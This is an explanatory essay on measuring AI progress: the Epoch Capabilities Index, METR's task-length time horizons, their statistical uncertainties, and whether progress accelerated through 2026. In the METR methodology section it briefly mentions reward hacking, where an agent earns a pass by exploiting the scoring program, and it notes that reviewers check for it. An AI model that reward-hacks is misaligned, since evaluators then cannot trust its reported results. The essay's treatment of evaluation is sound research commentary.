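The model also reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. But a version that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, predicted held-out scores just as accurately. The choice between the two shapes is therefore a modelling assumption, which supports the objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that such assumptions determine the size of the ECI's intervals.

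### Is one number enough?

A single ability score makes sense only because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

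Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's results run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and those two would rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings of models released within a few months of each other can differ more from test to test, so a high correlation over many years is weak evidence of which of two current models is better at a particular task.

The Rosetta Stone paper found such differences by looking at where its predictions failed. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

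Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The largest component explained about half the variation and gave positive weight to every leading benchmark, as expected if it reflects a general ability. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. The method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores using results from similar models, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is.

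The article offers two explanations for the general component. A single underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, so that improving it improves performance on all of them. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both explanations would produce similar benchmark scores, but their implications for extrapolation differ. If there is a single underlying ability, a higher index should also mean better performance on tasks that nobody has tested. If the abilities are separate, gains may be confined to areas developers have invested in, and will continue only while developers keep paying for them.

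Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill follow general ability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which skills are unusual.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a separate ability scale from 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast AI prices fall at a given level of quality. Its ranking of models has a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI's across 504 models, though Zhu points out that almost any competent measure would pass this check. Zhu could not determine whether capability has one dimension or several, because too few models had taken the same tests to analyze whether the scores left unexplained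 by general ability followed common patterns. One hint of several dimensions was that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked models differently from older tests of knowledge. On chess puzzles, a scale fitted to individual answers had almost no relation to general ability, with a correlation of 0.098, though this involved only 20 models.

Zhu also found that two scales can rank models in nearly the same order but differ in the distances between them. Ten benchmarks link the older models in Zhu's data to the newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which may be a sign of contamination. Removing those six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it reduced the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices from about 59% a year to 32% when Zhu took the ability estimates at face value. Under the method Zhu had chosen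 in advance, the change was smaller and may have been due to chance. The average ability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks, so removing them affected the estimate of overall progress less than the distances between individual models.

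## How fast is the length of tasks that models can complete growing?

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models on one scale, but a point on that scale has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

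### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They earn bonuses for speed or success, according to *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An attempt fails if the person gives up, submits a wrong answer or runs past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

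An agent built on the model then attempts the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and a program marks each attempt as pass or fail. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It contains 66 short tasks that METR wrote for the purpose, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

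For each AI model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, and log is the natural logarithm. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

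The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it is

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

where 1/4 is the ratio of failures to successes. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.58, which are close to METR's early-2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.092, or about 1.1 hours. A steeper curve with β = 1 and the same 50% horizon would put it at three hours. The curve with β = 0.58 gives these predictions:

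| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1.1 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The success rate falls slowly over a very wide range of task lengths. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, as in the formula that Sinha and colleagues used, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours instead of 1.1. The actual curve is flatter partly because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

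The 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to people who need reliable results. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days, and were about two doublings apart. Tasks that models could complete half the time would therefore take another 14 months to reach an 80% success rate. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about ten times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of more than three doublings.

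METR does not publish a 99% horizon. The example curve would put it at about 16 seconds, but at that level a few faulty tasks or a different choice of curve could change the estimate completely.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the METR paper, is introduced with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR once put at four hours and 50 minutes. That figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they took the people METR timed, not how long the model can work unattended. METR says that an agent that completes a task is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes code in one go and has to look up less. An agent could run for a whole day and still have a horizon of ten minutes, if it failed most tasks that take people longer than that.

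METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project would often finish sooner, so a 12-hour horizon may correspond to much less than 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

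### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Comparing only the first and last models in their series gives nearly the same rate. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or about ten and a half doublings, one every 6.8 months.

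METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision that increased the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Most of the models behind those two figures were the same, so the rise in estimated growth from 4.6 times a year to 6.9 times comes largely from the change of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from two hours and 18 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for late models made the trend line steeper.

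On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. All these estimates can be compared as yearly growth, since task length with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

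| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year | Range of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | – | 3.3 times | – |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times | 3.3 to 7.1 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times | 4.8 to 10.6 times |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | – | 17 times | – |
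| November 2026, longer tasks | recent frontier models | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months | 10 times | 5 to 52 times |

The latest estimate is by far the least certain when expressed as yearly growth. At the slow end of its interval, models would need about a year to go from one-day tasks to one-week tasks, and at the fast end about five months. The table also doesn't show a steady acceleration, because each row uses a different set of models and tasks. METR's November estimate is slower than the 89-day doubling time it found in January for models since 2024, and researchers still dispute how much progress sped up in 2024. But the later estimates all put growth well above the original 3.3 times a year.

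According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues extend the trend to project a horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. Going from 40 hours to 200 takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at the central estimate of the doubling time. The interval around that estimate gives a range of five to eleven months, without accounting for uncertainty about the starting point.

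Two hundred hours is slightly more than a month of full-time work. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected models to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, if the trend held and the results carried over to real work. The new extrapolation reaches that length more than two and a half years before that period ends. It depends on the same two conditions, and METR calls it naive because the calculation leaves out the causes of progress, such as computing power and training methods.

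### Tasks that call for judgement

A program can score most of METR's older tasks. Developers can use the same kind of automatic check in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Training this way has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The central question about the horizon is therefore how far progress on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, carries over to other work.

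METR's November update includes some open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

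The two results show a gap in ability, but not how quickly it is closing. If no model produces a useful design, the test is at its floor, and a model that nearly succeeds gets the same result as one that is nowhere close. GPT-3 was also at the floor on HumanEval, as was GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Verified, and both tests saturated within a few years. The same could happen here, though it may take longer if developers can't check designs automatically during training.

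METR has also begun to rely on individual demanding tasks to assess new models. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. In the public contest of that name, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

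### Why the horizons of the best models are so uncertain

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite has far fewer long tasks than short ones, and Opus 4.6 passed so many of them that there is little evidence of where its ability ends. This is also why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. The tasks that Opus 4.6 failed are evidence against a very long horizon, but there are only a few of them, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

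Adding long tasks to the suite reduces the uncertainty in the estimates, but so far only temporarily. With the old suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate, and the January revision reduced this to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 5.5 times its central estimate. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

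The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the other 26. In a later research note, METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single person's measured time was within a factor of three of the true length in only 80% of cases.

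Such errors can make a model's horizon look too long, because the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to have been overestimated, and a model that passes them gets too much credit. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested a horizon 25% to 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, but METR considers the method very uncertain. In a simpler test, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long, which shortened the horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%.

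#### The shape of the curve

Some of the uncertainty comes from the statistical method. Until March 2026, METR's software included a regularization penalty, a common way to discourage extreme values, that grew with β². METR had not intended it to affect the results, but it made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks, where a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. Correcting the error lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The error also made the horizons of early, weaker models too short, so growth looked a little faster than it was, including in the January estimates.

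A failure on an easy task can have a similar effect. Under the logistic curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon should almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds. Models occasionally do, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. METR tested this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

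METR then tried eleven other ways of relating success to length, including curves that allow for occasional lapses and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model, which seems to add more noise than information.

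Estimates can also depend on whether public tasks are included. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving it out changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, however, the horizon dropped by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5 on several of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them, although the pattern resembles contamination. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good in general at optimization problems, which make up RE-Bench. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate.

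Combining the private tasks with the correction for noise gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes, near the bottom of METR's original interval. The interval therefore covers even this fairly sceptical analysis, but the estimate of 12 hours was probably too high.

#### Errors that leave the growth rate intact

Some corrections lengthen the horizons. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed. If three of four people give up on a task and the fourth finishes in two hours, the task is probably harder than "two hours" suggests. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3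 in either direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would shift the date at which models reach a given task length by only a little over four months. A forecast of when models will complete month-long tasks therefore depends much more on whether growth continues than on the exact horizon today.

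Only an error that differs between short and long tasks would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, though the available data could not test this. Long tasks would then look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. This would make the estimated horizons of recent models too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. The overestimation of the longest tasks' lengths would have the opposite effect.

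### Equal multiples are not equally hard

Measuring growth by a doubling time assumes that every doubling in task length is the same kind of step, whether from two minutes to four or from eight hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, independently of how long it takes people, and then compared that difficulty with the time people take.

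For most task lengths, difficulty rose in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, as METR assumes. Between about two and 30 minutes, however, it hardly rose. A 20-minute task in METR's suite was only slightly harder for a model than a three-minute task, so a model needed only a small gain in ability to progress from two-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

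Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period may reflect the selection of tasks rather than unusually fast progress. But task selection can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to about a working week, because difficulty rises steadily over that range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their curves predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method did, and the two methods' estimates differed most for models in or near the flat stretch.

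Whether a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable is a further question, which no curve fitted to task lengths can settle.

### The case against the graph

Transformer's article mainly criticizes the conclusions that people draw from METR's chart. Researchers and businesspeople share the chart as evidence that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but it covers software tasks. The article objects that these tasks differ too much from real work to support such a conclusion, a problem it calls "task unrealism".

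METR largely agrees with the critics. It says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, for three reasons. Such a horizon corresponds to a newcomer's working day, not an experienced professional's. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's own experiments also support the critics, since agents did worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

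The two sides disagree more about how to use the measurement than about the measurement itself. The unrealistic tasks are a strong reason not to read "12 hours" as the length of an office assignment that one could hand to a model. They are a weaker reason to doubt the growth rate, because a model that can complete clean tasks ten times as long as its predecessor could has clearly improved at something. The objection would undermine the trend only if performance on messy work were growing more slowly, and testing that requires results on messy tasks from several generations of models.

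*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original suite because only 14 of its tasks fell within the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time, so passing one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of those 14 tasks tested machine-learning and cybersecurity skills, in which companies were deliberately training their models. A developer could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, without a comparable improvement on other kinds of tasks.

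The larger suite of January 2026 reduced the problem of having too few tasks, and keeping most tasks private makes it hard to train on the answers. Companies can still train models on the same kinds of tasks. A model trained heavily on cybersecurity may really be better at it, but the horizon for other kinds of work may not grow as fast.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

In a follow-up study, METR estimated time horizons in several other domains. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model could therefore complete programming tasks that take a person a day but fail at other work that takes a person a few minutes. Ord gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that are quick for people and hard for models.

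If two domains have the same doubling time, the one with the shorter horizon stays a fixed number of years behind. A domain with horizons 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months and almost four years at seven months. If its doubling time is also longer, the gap widens every year. Estimating when models will manage a particular kind of work therefore requires both its current horizon and its doubling time.

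Even within programming, the choice of tasks makes a large difference. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML, one of the benchmarks in the ECI. It found a doubling time of about five months, similar to METR's figures, but horizons almost four times as long. Part of that difference may be due to how the task lengths were estimated. Nobody had timed people on WeirdML, so its creator gave language models detailed descriptions of the tasks and examples of code that had reached each score, and asked them to estimate how long a person would need.

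Horizons on the companies' own work, however, appear much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's latest rate if horizons for internal work grew as fast as those on the benchmark. Naam argues that they have been growing much more slowly.

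## Has progress accelerated since 2024?

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase in pace that Epoch AI puts at 90%. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizon has grown 40% faster since October 2024, enough to shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

Whether progress has accelerated depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In minutes, the growth of the time horizon accelerates even if its doubling time stays the same, because each doubling adds more minutes than the last. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which have horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. In minutes, the gain between these two versions was larger than all earlier progress combined. Epoch AI therefore uses the logarithm of the horizon, which rises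 in a straight line when the doubling time is constant and curves upwards only when the doubling time shrinks.

The earlier of the two ECI rates is less certain. In the scores Epoch AI published with its comparison, the best model of December 2021, Google's GLaM, has 109 points. GPT-4, from March 2023, has 126, and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, has 127. The best score therefore rose by about 13 points a year up to GPT-4 and then by about one point in 13 months. The earlier rate of 8 points a year averages these two periods, and the later rate is measured from April 2024, just as the slow period ends. The oldest scores are also very rough. GLaM's interval, for example, is 27 points wide. Progress since April 2024 has been steadier, with Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026.

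### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
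- a line that may bend once, at whichever date fits best
- a curve that steepens only logarithmically
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so the researchers tested each curve on data they had not used to fit it. They fitted the curve to the early results, predicted the later ones, added one more observation, and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first round used only data up to June 2024. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

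Progress sped up on three of the measures instead of following a single straight line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit these three measures best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The result also held when the researchers filled in values between releases, so more frequent releases alone don't explain it.

The two-line fit benefits from some hindsight, since nobody fitting curves in mid-2024 would have known to group reasoning models separately. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that developers made within a few months, including using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer. The fit shows roughly when the pace changed and in which models, but it can't separate these causes.

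WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its scores best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show faster progress consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

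### Why the same data allow very different forecasts

Several other accelerating curves predicted the three measures nearly as well as the two lines did. Epoch AI counted a curve among the best fits if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of reruns, each of which left out one release or a tenth of the data. Enough curves met this threshold that the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

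An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose an index stands at 165 today, and t is the time from today in years. A straight line, 165 + 12.4t, a quadratic, 165 + 16t + 1.88t², and a hyperbola, 80.2 + 424/(5 − t), give these values:

| Time | Straight line | Quadratic | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 140 | 141 | 141 |
| One year ago | 153 | 151 | 151 |
| Today | 165 | 165 | 165 |
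| In six months | 171 | 173 | 174 |
| In one year | 177 | 183 | 186 |
| In three years | 202 | 230 | 292 |

At the past dates shown, the curves differ by at most two points, while the intervals around the best models' ECI scores are about six points wide. No test on two years of such data could tell the curves apart, and six months from now they would still differ by only three points. In three years they would differ by 90 points, almost four times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in five years the hyperbola would have no finite value.

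Forecasts for the next few months are therefore fairly safe whichever accelerating curve one picks, but a forecast for 2029 depends mostly on that choice. The two separate lines imply that the present rate will continue, while the exponential and the hyperbola imply that it will keep rising. The difference is even greater for the time horizon. Epoch AI had already taken its logarithm, so an exponential curve implies that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

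### Did the tests cause the bend?

Lewis argues that part of the acceleration may come from a change in the tests. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these, so the index may have shifted towards their strengths around the time these models were released.

Suppose models gain 5 points a year on knowledge tests and 15 on reasoning tests, and neither rate changes. An index weighted three quarters to knowledge and one quarter to reasoning would rise by 7.5 points a year. With the weights reversed, it would rise by 12.5. Reversing the weights in 2024 would therefore make the index rise two thirds faster, even though the models were improving no faster on either kind of test.

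The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for some benchmarks separating models more sharply than others. But this correction assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve and measure the same ability. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. The benchmarks behind the ECI have therefore changed over time, though that alone doesn't show that its scores are wrong.

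Two of Epoch AI's other measures loosely fit this explanation. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, and it shows no bend. In the mathematics index, the only test from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others. The bend in that index looks smaller to Lewis than the one in the ECI, but Lewis admits this may be wishful thinking. WeirdML's lack of a bend could equally be due to its restricted set-up or short record, as Epoch AI suggests.

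METR's task suite also combines different kinds of tasks, so its time horizon may not independently confirm the acceleration. Roughly the shortest quarter of the tasks are single steps of software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks from the HCAST collection. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. For example, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises it on a chain of ten steps from 35% to 60%. Lewis notes that the models' overall scores began to climb faster at about 25%, when the models had completed most of the short tasks and were starting to succeed on HCAST tasks.

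Other results suggest that the two sets of tasks behave differently. In METR's original paper, the trend was steeper for HCAST alone than for the full suite. A difference in slope would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted all its failures on short tasks as passes. Without those failures, the curve could follow the steeper decline on the longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis adds further support. They found a flat stretch in the difficulty of METR's tasks, which frontier models crossed at about the same time.

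Lewis nevertheless calls the case far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the new benchmarks really were sharper and the ECI had corrected for it properly. The slopes may also depend on which models were tested. Most of the testing has involved recent models, with ECI scores of around 150, and much easier or harder benchmarks may have shallow slopes because those models score near the top or bottom of them.

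Part of the jump is certainly real. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, written reasoning made a very large difference on the same test, so a change of tests can't explain the gain. The experiment doesn't show how much such a gain should raise an index of general capability.

Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. This apparent acceleration has the same problem as the index. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased, without either company needing to speed up.

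The best way to settle the question would be to give models from 2022 to 2026 the same benchmarks, covering the whole range of ability with a constant mix of subjects, and check whether the bend remains. It would be easier to recalculate the ECI using only benchmarks from before 2024, and to look for a bend in METR's results on HCAST alone. Lewis did not refit the ECI on older or newer benchmarks, because with so few scores, noise could make a bend disappear. That is a fair reason not to rely on a negative result, but a bend that survived would be strong evidence against Lewis's explanation. The Rosetta Stone paper checked its results by dropping benchmarks at random, but this doesn't settle the matter because a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of tests.

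### A second acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR reported another acceleration after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and conducted about 15 staff interviews. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

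METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Nearly all of the earlier period falls after the April 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI found, so the new acceleration would be in addition to that one, and the join between METR's short and long tasks could not explain it.

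The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

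The answer also depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. Recent internal models make that reading hard to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public ECI shows little sign of a second acceleration at OpenAI. The company's score rose by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year, the pace Epoch AI had already found after April 2024.

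METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This conclusion also draws on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

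With uncertainty this wide, it matters little whether the central estimate is just above or just below two. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

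On 18 November, OpenAI published a trend for its own version of the index, the OpenAI ECI. *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the index as one of three measures of OpenAI's research output, alongside lines of code changed and experiments run. The index is the most relevant of the three to acceleration, because agents can produce more code and run more experiments without making the next model any better. Like AECI, it is a company's measurement of its own progress.

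### Which gains would last?

The two accelerations probably have different main causes. Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI tools began to help researchers at the leading companies. That rules out AI assistance as the cause of the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, but AI assistance could have contributed to METR's second acceleration, which begins 18 months later, in October 2025.

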